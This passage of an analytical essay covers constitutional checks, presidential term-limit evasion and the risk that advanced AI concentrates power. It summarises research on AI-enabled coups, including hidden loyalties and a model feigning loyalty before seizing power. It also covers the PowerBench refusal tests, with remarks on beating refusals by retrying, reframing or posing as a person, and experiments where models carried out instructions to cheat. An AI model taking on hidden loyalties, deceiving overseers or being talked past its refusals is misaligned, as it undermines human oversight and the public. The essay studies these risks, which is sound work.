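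Laboratory evidence is closer to the relationship between a ruler and those who restrain him. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one participant, the principal, set a minimum level of performance for another, the agent, who then chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. In *Distrust*, their 2004 working paper on the research, principals who set no minimum earned more on average than those who did. But three later replications, with 364 participants in total, mostly found that control had much smaller negative effects.

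Even if the original result is right, it may not apply to a constitution. A principal who set a minimum chose to restrict one particular agent, who could reasonably take it personally. Impeachment rules apply to every president, including those whom everyone trusts. Frey and colleagues say that control harms motivation most when the controller and the controlled deal with each other closely, which suggests that general rules should do less harm than a suspicious boss.

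The worked example can also include this objection. Suppose 5 per cent of rulers would be bad without checks, so the average result is −0.5. If checks raise the share of bad rulers to *q*, the average result with checks is 6 − 26 · *q*. This falls to −0.5 when *q* is 25 per cent, so distrust would have to make bad rulers five times as common to cancel out the benefit of checks.

A finding by Bohnet and Frey may matter more for the design of checks. In their model, people keep contracts when enforcement is weak or strong, but not when it is in between. In a laboratory experiment, weak enforcement made people more trustworthy and medium enforcement made them less so, which supported the model's prediction about motivation. If politicians respond the same way, a moderately enforced check could be worse than none, because it would signal distrust without deterring anyone.

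### Risks that come from the precautions

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule makes a different objection in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). Precautions against abuse carry their own risks, so he thinks constitution-makers should weigh all the risks instead of guarding only against the worst ruler. A country that bans a peacetime army to prevent a coup might be unable to resist an invasion. If limits are too tight for a government to handle an emergency, people may welcome a strongman who ignores those limits.

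Montesquieu criticized the Roman tribunes for blocking executive action as well as legislation, and thought that actions which must be quick should not be subject to a veto. Madison had doubts about giving the president an absolute veto, because a timid president might not use it on ordinary occasions and a treacherous one might abuse it in a crisis.

In the example, suppose checks prevent one good ruler in ten from acting in time during a war or an epidemic, so his result falls from +6 to −50. The average result for a good ruler with checks then falls to 0.4, and the share of bad rulers above which checks are worthwhile rises from about 2 to about 5 per cent. This harm is substantial, but checks are still worthwhile unless bad rulers are very rare.

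The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a middle course in 1998. He thought institutions should first try to select people who are inclined to act well, and then use mild sanctions that do not treat them as criminals. Institutions should also have severe penalties for the few knaves who get through, but use them only after gentler methods have failed. This would avoid insulting the honest majority, which is Frey's concern.

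The approach seems well suited to a tax office or a hospital, where someone above the offender can always impose the next penalty. It is riskier for a head of government, because a president who responds to the first warning by replacing judges and army commanders may then be able to escape the next penalty. Choosing leaders for their honesty is also an uncertain protection, since honest leaders in the Swiss pay experiments became more selfish as their power grew, just as others did.

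### Presidents who tried to stay

Term limits are a good test of Madison's doubts about parchment barriers, because it is easy to tell when a president has overstayed. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) identified 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president's last permitted term was due to end. They found 60 serious attempts to get around the limit, nearly all to benefit the sitting president, and 40 succeeded. The table sorts the attempts by their main strategy.

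| Strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Leaders tried to stay in power on 60 of 234 occasions, or about a quarter, although according to the article's abstract, a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, and about half did outside the strongest democracies. In 46 of the 60 cases, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election, so these elections did not keep out people who would later try to stay.

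None of these presidents simply ignored the limit. Versteeg and colleagues contrast this with how governments treat vaguer rules. China's government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it. But to let Xi Jinping stay on as president beyond 2023, the legislature formally removed the term limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour. A clear rule at least forces a president to act openly, which gives opponents something to organise against.

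Term limits give little protection against a president who already controls the institutions that could change them. All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, whereas 11 of the 15 attempts to add one term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because only the strongest presidents try to abolish them. In Rwanda, parliament and 98.9 per cent of voters approved an amendment in 2015 that limited future presidents to two five-year terms but allowed Paul Kagame to stay until 2034.

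Most of the failed attempts failed because the public resisted. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliament buildings. Colombia's was the only national court to stop an attempt, blocking a third term for the popular president Álvaro Uribe. Courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. This does not prove that protest works better than litigation, since people may protest more readily against a president who is already weak, and weak presidents are less likely to control the courts.

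The number of failed attempts to stay in office probably understates what term limits achieve. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but never tried because he knew he would not succeed. Versteeg and colleagues do not count his case as an attempt, and nobody knows how many other presidents held back for the same reason.

Dixon and Landau suggest in *Constitutional End Games* (2020) that presidents with authoritarian ambitions are more likely to obey a term limit if they can return after a break. The break gives other politicians time to gain strength. But a president can obey this weaker kind of limit and lose very little power. In 2008, Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's ban on more than two consecutive terms by handing the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, and Versteeg and colleagues conclude that Putin kept control throughout.

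Suppose checks restrain only one bad ruler in three, the share of evasion attempts that failed. A bad ruler under checks then does 140 units of harm on average instead of 20. The threshold rises to about 6 per cent, so even unreliable checks are worth having unless a smaller share of rulers than that are bad.

### The American checks in 2025

Madison expected members of Congress to defend the powers of Congress. Hume's point about party suggests why they may not, since a legislator whose career depends on the president's party has little to gain by resisting him. Impeachment trials show this in both parties. In 1999 no Democratic senator voted to convict Bill Clinton, and in 2020 only one Republican voted to convict Donald Trump. Seven Republicans voted to convict at Trump's second trial in 2021, but the 57 votes against him were ten short of the two-thirds required.

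In 2025 Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress, so his opponents relied heavily on the courts, with mixed results. In May the Supreme Court stopped the government from deporting a group of Venezuelan detainees under a 1798 law while their case continued. In June it limited the power of individual district judges to suspend a policy for the whole country. In 2024 it had ruled that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

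Critics think the last two decisions weaken the restraints on the president, while supporters think they protect an elected president from judges and prosecutors who exceed their own powers. Both sides can cite Madison's essays, because he wanted every branch to be able to resist the others and in 1788 feared the legislature more than the president.

Mulholland (2025), in *The Twice and Future President*, reports that the Trump Organization sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and that Trump made remarks suggesting he was open to a third term. Constitutional amendment is the most common way around term limits elsewhere, but it is very unlikely to work in the United States because three-quarters of the states would have to approve repealing the two-term limit. However, the Twenty-Second Amendment restricts how often someone can be elected president, not how long they can serve. Years before Trump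 took office, the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar argued that two politicians could take turns as president and vice president, allowing one of them to hold power for up to sixteen years. Other lawyers dispute such readings, and courts have not decided whether the plan would be legal.

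## Control of advanced AI by a few people

Courts and legislatures can restrain a president only if officials and soldiers side with them. Every ruler, even Leopold II in the Congo, has needed people like these, and they can refuse to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and other staff. A small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, which was well beyond the systems available when the report was published in April 2025.

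### Why coups have needed other people

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers take over by force or the threat of it, from executive coups, in which a head of state gradually dismantles the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are very rare in mature democracies.

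Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains how a small part of an army can seize power. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so they join whichever side they expect to succeed. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers believe the announcement and join them, which makes it true. Even then, the new rulers need the rest of society to cooperate. In Ghana, a military government handed power back because dissatisfaction with it was so widespread.

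A simple calculation shows what AI could change. Suppose a president needs *n* officers to carry out an illegal order, and each has a chance *r* of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a coup needs 100 officers to obey, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all obey is about 0.6 per cent. If copies of one AI system replace the officers, they will probably all decide alike, which would raise that chance to 95 per cent. The difference is smaller in practice, because real officers watch one another and a coup can survive some refusals. AI could also be a stronger check than people, since a system that reliably refused would do so in all 100 posts.

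Relying on people to refuse orders has often failed, as it did under Leopold and Mao. Replacing people with AI would therefore remove the most protection in countries where refusal now works. Davidson gives the United States as an example, because its soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too.

### Loyal systems and exclusive access

AI could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots may then carry out an illegal order. Leaders have reasons to want obedient systems even if they plan no coup. A better rule is also hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. Having AI stay out of such disputes would not solve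 the problem, because, as Davidson points out, a plotter backed by a tenth of an army's systems would win if the rest did nothing.

An AI could also have a hidden loyalty. It would appear to serve the ministry or army that used it while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. In 2025, Forethought judged that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. This protection weakens as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people are there to notice. One generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next, long before an army tested any of them.

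The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest AI. If everyone had it, rival groups could keep one another in check. But training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and companies use new models before releasing them. Within a company, executives could demand unmonitored access that their staff do not have. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because auditors would have to look for them with weaker AI.

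### Concentration without a coup

A few people could also end up in control without seizing a government. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, AI could weaken governments' incentive to look after their citizens. Governments have that incentive partly because healthy, educated people work more productively and pay more tax. They would lose this reason if AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead. Elections might continue, but they would have less influence if technology changed a great deal between them.

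But a ruler's need for people's work protects them only if they can refuse to do it. Leopold's subjects in Belgium could refuse, but the Congolese who collected rubber for him mostly could not. AI would threaten that protection by making strikes pointless.

Large projects also need many people who think the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A company with an AI workforce would need to persuade far fewer people.

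AI could also distort what people know. 80,000 Hours imagines a council of officials and AI executives that controls American AI development. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power. The council's economic models, which run on one of the merging companies' systems, predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is in the national interest. Unlike Mao's officials, who misled him out of fear, these advisers would mislead people because of who had built them.

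The scenario shows how this could happen, but it doesn't show that it is likely. 80,000 Hours also lists developments that could work against it: more companies may learn to build leading models, competition may give ordinary people access to them, and AI may make governments more transparent.

### Objections to the coup argument

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be able to remove the safeguards first, as many presidents have removed term limits. Forethought accepts this but thinks safeguards would still help. It argues that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The argument about suppliers seems the weakest, since a government can pressure a company or switch to another. The argument about opportunity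 is more convincing, because it holds even if safeguards cannot stop the most determined leaders.

Another objection is that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons and test them carefully. Forethought replies that armies could rush for fear of falling behind a rival, and that a plotter would not need the whole army. A few battalions have been enough in the past when other forces stayed out.

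Competition between AI companies might also prevent any one of them from becoming dominant. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but notes that executives at one of several competing companies could still misuse their positions. A lead of a few months could also become very large once AI speeds up AI research. Past coups provide no test of these replies, because no plotter has yet been able to replace soldiers with machines.

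### Who has the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. It was published on 24 November and relied on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

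Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some want future ones to stay inside the companies. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it might slow down or hold back.

Withholding a dangerous model keeps it from criminals but gives the company exclusive access to it. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that if releasing general strategic capabilities to the public is too risky, a company should share them with many of its own staff, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government.

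The Axios report is good evidence that the companies have access to models the public lacks. It does not show that a few executives have access their staff lack, which Forethought finds more worrying. At least two companies have such models, so no company has a monopoly. According to Mills's sources, the models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, so an executive could not count on their loyalty. Forethought warns that a coup could still happen, because a system that only pretended to be loyal might help someone take power and then take it for itself.

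### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work from the inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see such information and publish their conclusions.

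The Ukrainian news article Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which the table compares with METR's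 terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Findings from talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
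| Right to comment | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check those conclusions against the missing evidence. Readers of the Congo commission's report had the same problem.

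Evaluators' access can also be too narrow. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the evaluators' authority, because examiners are backed by a regulator, while the evaluators are there by agreement with the companies. Apollo mainly checks whether models might work against their developers, which is a different problem from an executive secretly using a model for his own ends. To guard against the latter, Forethought recommends audits with access to training data and code, and security measures that even senior executives cannot bypass.

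### Whether a model would refuse

Developers could also train AI to refuse, as a conscientious official would. Under Anthropic's published rules, its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and under OpenAI's, its models should not erode civic participation (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026, *PowerBench*). Forethought wants such rules to require AI to obey the law and to refuse to build hidden loyalties into other systems.

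Martorell and colleagues tested how readily 24 AI models, half American and half Chinese, help users gain power or reduce someone else's. They wrote 576 requests in settings such as offices, governments and families. They added 192 control requests that shifted no power but that a model might refuse for other reasons, such as one for dark fiction. They sent each request once to every model, and another model judged whether each answer gave any real help.

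| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused the three kinds of power request in this order. When the user wanted to take power, the models refused 13.8 per cent of requests if the loser was one person and 41.3 per cent if it was a whole society. They also refused more often when the request concerned government. Average refusal rates for power requests ranged from 1 to 35 per cent across models, and models that refused more of these requests also tended to refuse more control requests. Some of the difference between models therefore reflects general caution rather than a specific response to power.

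A refusal is not always the right answer. In one request, a foundation plans to let a single officer set an archive's licensing rules, which its contributors now vote on, and a new graduate asks how to get that job. The plan would take power from many people, but applying for the job is legal, and a helpful adviser might reasonably answer. None of the requests involved illegal or harmful means, so the results do not show how the models would respond to an order to arrest a judge.

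The test also allowed only one attempt, whereas a real user can try again. If a model refuses each attempt with an independent chance *r*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − *r*ᵏ

If a model has a 41 per cent chance of refusing each request, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 99 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it probably overstates the effect, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse similar ones. But a user can also change the framing. Most models refused more often in some languages than in others, and they refused AI agents more often than humans, so an agent may be refused less often if it poses as a person. A model in a new conversation may also know nothing about earlier attempts, unlike an officer, who can remember refusing an illegal order and warn colleagues.

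Martorell and colleagues tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary test of eight models, switching it on reduced refusals on average. They also tested the models as advisers, and a model that runs a ministry's software or controls a drone might behave differently.

The results are even less informative about the people with the best access. Forethought notes that AI companies' employees can use "helpful-only" versions of models, which have few safety guardrails. A chief executive with such a version would not face the refusals PowerBench measured. To learn whether an AI's refusal could replace a subordinate's, evaluators would have to give orders that a conscientious subordinate would reject to the versions that executives and officials use.

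## Whether the human evidence applies to people amplified by AI

If an AI system obeys whoever directs it, a lot depends on how that person behaves. Almost all the evidence on how power affects behaviour comes from people without AI. For it to apply to people whose ability to plan, act and influence others has grown greatly through AI, two conditions must hold. AI must give them power over others, not just more personal control, and this power must affect them much as older kinds of power affected managers, mayors and kings.

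### A scientist and an official

Suppose a biologist has AI assistants that read papers, plan experiments and write up results, so that she does in a month what once took her laboratory a year. She is far more capable, but nobody has to obey her. She has mostly gained personal control, which was associated with slightly less exploitative behaviour in the surveys of employees. She may even have lost some power if the assistants replace ten doctoral students whose careers would have depended on her.

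Suppose an official directs an AI workforce that assesses a million disability claims a year. He clearly has power over the claimants, because one change to his instructions can end benefits for thousands of them, and they can do nothing comparable to him. He has lost his human subordinates too, but he still has this power over the claimants, who no longer have a caseworker who might object on their behalf.

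In the pay experiments, leaders had power over their own followers. AI may remove many such relationships while giving people more power over outsiders. If so, the closer precedents are the Brazilian mayors who stole school money from their townspeople and the diplomats who blocked New Yorkers' driveways.

The biologist could still acquire power, because capability becomes power when other people can't refuse or protect themselves. If her assistants could help her make a dangerous virus, she could threaten millions of people without holding any office.

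It is unclear whether directing machines makes people feel powerful. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, argue that AI assistants give people new ways to experience and exercise power. Users can tell an assistant how to do a job as well as what to do, and so decide which ethical values it follows. But how powerful people feel may not match how much power they have. The biologist might feel powerful while commanding only software, and the official might feel almost nothing when he changes a rule for people he never meets. If power changes people mainly by making them feel powerful, the biologist could change more than the official.

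### Why AI might make the effects stronger

The official's position combines several conditions that made abuse easier or more harmful in earlier cases. His decisions affect far more people than a caseworker's. He also has more discretion, because an AI workforce can carry out policies that would once have been too laborious. In the pay experiments, more discretion was associated with more selfish choices. And he no longer depends on staff who might refuse or leak his orders.

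Accountability may weaken as well. Gratch and Fast warn that these new forms of power could bypass existing social checks. For example, the official can blame the system. *Hiding Behind Machines* tested this in the laboratory by letting participants delegate a task either to another person or to an algorithm. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, so any difference in how others treated the delegators could not come from the machine being better or worse at the task. The paper concludes that delegating to a machine may help people evade punishment.

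More people may also end up in positions like the official's. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that AI will automate junior office jobs first, which would give organisations more managers, each overseeing many AI agents. Most of these managers would have modest power, but few would have human subordinates who could object.

### The evolutionary argument

Another reason to expect the same effects is that AI would amplify people without changing their inherited dispositions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and others argue that evolution disposed humans to exploit power once they hold it. Among our ancestors, a man who used power to take more food and wives would usually have left more children. But nobody would have helped him become chief if he had announced that plan, and he would have had trouble hiding it because people are not very good liars.

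Evolution could have got around this by producing people who sincerely believe that the present leaders are corrupt and that they themselves would rule for everyone's benefit. Once in power, they find they enjoy it and feel they deserve its rewards. They never planned to deceive anyone, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them before they took power.

The argument combines the change and opportunity explanations, because the disposition was there all along but affects what people want only after they gain power. If the argument is right, an amplified person's good intentions are weak evidence of how they will behave later. Knowing that others have gone wrong this way may help people resist, but it could also convince them that they are the exception.

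Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) makes a simpler version of the argument. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. AI developers, by contrast, can watch their systems closely and try to reward only good behaviour. Partly for this reason, Forethought leans towards thinking that a person who took over the world with AI would be worse than an AI that took over itself. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to amplify humans because they trust humans more than machines. But Forethought calls the note rough and warns that future AI training may reward getting tasks done much more than being kind.

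The evolutionary argument is hard to test. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to restrain men who try to dominate them, so few of our ancestors may have had much power to exploit. Evolution might also have favoured a mixture of types, some more dangerous than others, rather than one shared disposition. And people could enjoy power because it helps them get almost anything they want, without having any special instinct for abusing it. The argument gives a reason to expect power to corrupt, but it doesn't show how strongly or how often.

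### Why the evidence might not carry over

The laboratory evidence is a weak basis for predicting how people with enormous power will behave. The stakes were small, power lasted about an hour, and several well-known results failed to replicate. A student who takes a few extra dollars from a classmate may be no more likely than anyone else to misuse an AI workforce. But the failed replications don't show that great power is harmless, since in most of them participants only recalled having power.

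The rulers in the historical cases had far more power, but they came to it in unusual ways. Mao rose through civil war and party purges. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that Mao, Hitler and Stalin shared traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which may help people win power. Althaus and Baumann contrast these three with less harmful leaders who rose within fairly autocratic systems, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. If violent struggles select violent people, we can learn little from tyrants about a scientist who gets access to a better AI model. But Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may find dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm.

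Hereditary kings did not have to fight for power in the same way, but they grew up expecting to rule, often among relatives who might try to depose them. An engineer who gains power at 40 has neither fought for it in that way nor grown up expecting to rule.

The people AI amplifies most may not be typical engineers, however. Forethought points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power probably got there by being unusually ruthless. *Does power corrupt?* similarly argues that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the same reckless gambler before and after he made his billions, which makes him an example of corrupt people gaining power rather than of power corrupting them. This is one observer's impression, but it shows why selection could favor corrupt people in business as well as in war. Selection should matter little if millions of people get similar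 AI at work, but it could matter as much as it did for dictators if a handful compete to control the best systems.

Forethought also suggests that a ruler with very advanced technology and plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat others. But this would not protect people from a ruler who enjoys cruelty, wants revenge or, like Mao, does great harm without seeking wealth.

Finally, AI could improve a ruler's judgment. Mao's officials sent him false reports because they feared him, but an AI adviser need not fear anyone. A ruler could ask it for the strongest objection to his plan without first persuading it that honesty was safe. The benefit would depend on whether he asked and whether the answer changed his mind.

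### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on delegating tasks to machines. In the first main study, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them. A second study with 801 people also let participants choose whether to delegate. The two studies gave similar results, shown rounded in the table.

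| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people cheat without having to spell out the cheating to the machine or to themselves. In terms of the Swiss model of corruption, the dial lowers *c*, the psychological cost of breaking the norm, without giving anyone power.

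In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar experiment on tax, participants intended machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and humans 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. So the vagueness of the dial seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine, although the researchers did not test the dial with human agents.

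Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they obeyed. When the instructions called for complete cheating, human agents obeyed in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, even though refusing cost them money. The four AI models obeyed in about 95 per cent of cases in the dice task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced cheating the most, but someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

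These results bear on the opportunity explanation because they suggest that a leader who moves from human staff to AI could get more dishonest work done without becoming any less honest. They don't show that power corrupts, since the researchers gave nobody power over anyone else. A person could earn at most 60 cents from ten die rolls, and honest reports would have earned 35 cents on average. Cheating on the dice took money only from the researchers' budget, while tax evasion reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

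Delegation can also have the opposite effect. In a collective-risk game, everyone in a group is likely to suffer a loss unless the members contribute enough between them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more cooperatively when artificial agents played for them. These players risked a loss if the group failed, whereas the die rollers could only gain by lying. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI's effect on cooperation depends partly on such incentives and on the institutions around them.

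### Advice from a flattering chatbot

Many people worry that sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them, will push them towards more extreme decisions. If so, a ruler could be worse off with an AI adviser than without one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophantic AI makes decisions more extreme. Their 1,500 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger.

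Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without advice or after chatting for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Yet it brought the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to move those decisions further apart.

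This seems to be because the chatbot also gave people useful information, and they partly discounted its flattery. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no advice did. Participants also found it less useful, so they did not want as much agreement as possible.

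This is encouraging about judgment, but we can learn little from it about power. Conlon and Schwardmann did not compare powerful people with powerless ones, and the participants had no subordinates who were afraid to disagree with them. Convergence in how people share $3 with a stranger shows only that they agreed more, since selfish people could have become more generous or generous people more selfish. Advice also made people more confident in their decisions, including on questions with no correct answer, but Mao did not need more confidence.

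Unlike the participants, a ruler could also choose his adviser's instructions. If he kept adjusting them until the adviser stopped annoying him, he would weaken the benefit the experiment found. To learn what AI advice does to powerful people, researchers would have to randomly give some participants real power over others, give an AI adviser to half of the powerful and half of the powerless, and present everyone with the same choices. They could then see whether the advice reduced or increased any effect of power.

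### Fifty people with a small risk each

Even if most amplified people behave well, the number of such people matters. Suppose 50 people each direct a powerful AI workforce, and each has a 2 per cent chance of gravely abusing it at some point. The figures are invented. If the 50 people act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. Halving each person's risk to 1 per cent still leaves a chance of about 39 per cent. To bring it below 10 per cent, each person's risk would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent, a tenth of what it was.

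The 50 may not be independent, though. They may use the same models, hear the same advice or copy one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that when institutions depend on shared models, their failures may happen together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of circumstances in which each person has a 20 per cent risk of abusing their power, and that otherwise nobody would. Each person's overall risk is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one grave abuse falls to about 10 per cent. But when abuse does happen, about ten people are abusing their power at once, which makes it harder to contain.

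Mutual checks can also reduce the risk. If the others stop half of all attempted abuses, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 64 to 39 per cent, the same as if everyone's risk had halved. If they stop nine in ten, it falls to about 10 per cent. Fear of failure might also deter some people from trying. But these figures assume the others are willing and able to act, and ten people misusing similar AI systems at the same time would be much harder to stop than one.

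It might seem safer to give all the power to one person, who on these figures has only a 2 per cent chance of abusing it. That depends on how much harm each person can do. Suppose one person with all the power could do 100 units of harm, while each of the 50 could do 2. The average harm is then the same:

One person: 0.02 × 100 = 2

Fifty people: 50 × 0.02 × 2 = 2

If checks stop nine abuses in ten, the average for the 50 drops to 0.2, while nobody can check the single ruler. But if any of the 50 could cause all 100 units of harm alone, for example by releasing a virus, sharing control among them would be far more dangerous than leaving it with one ruler. Sharing power therefore works well for armies and budgets, where each person's share is limited, but badly for capabilities that any one person could use to cause a catastrophe.

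### How supporters of amplification reply

Some of the fullest discussions of amplification concern biological methods, such as selecting embryos for higher intelligence, but many of the arguments also apply to AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by a researcher working on human intelligence amplification (HIA), starts by arguing that making people more intelligent is probably good. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly right.

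*HIA and X-risk part 2*, the same researcher's list of possible dangers, answers that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a sudden change could leave those laws and institutions unable to control people who had become more capable. Amplification might also make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be dangerous without also gaining an adult's self-control.

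Screening is the most direct way to deal with dangerous individuals. Althaus and Baumann want hard-to-fake tests for psychopathic, sadistic and similar traits, and suggest asking former colleagues as well as the candidates. Existing questionnaires and interviews depend mostly on what candidates say about themselves. Someone who is ruthless, clever and self-controlled can lie in them, and has probably avoided any diagnosis or criminal record. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes restricting biological amplification to good people as largely infeasible and ethically very fraught.

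Screening also reduces only the risk that exists when people are tested. Suppose a test could remove 80 per cent of the people who would abuse their power. In the example of the 50, each person's risk would fall from 2 to about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one grave abuse from 64 to about 18 per cent. But if half the risk came from changes that power causes after the test, each person's risk would fall only to about 1.2 per cent, and the overall chance would still be about 45 per cent. In the second Swiss pay experiment, honest leaders grew more selfish as their power increased, so the risk that develops after the test may not be small.

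Increasing people's capabilities gradually would deal with that problem better, because others could watch how they behaved at each stage before allowing the next. The official might first direct AI on a thousand claims, with people checking a sample of the decisions. But behaviour under supervision may not predict behaviour without it, since a patient person could behave well until nobody could stop him.

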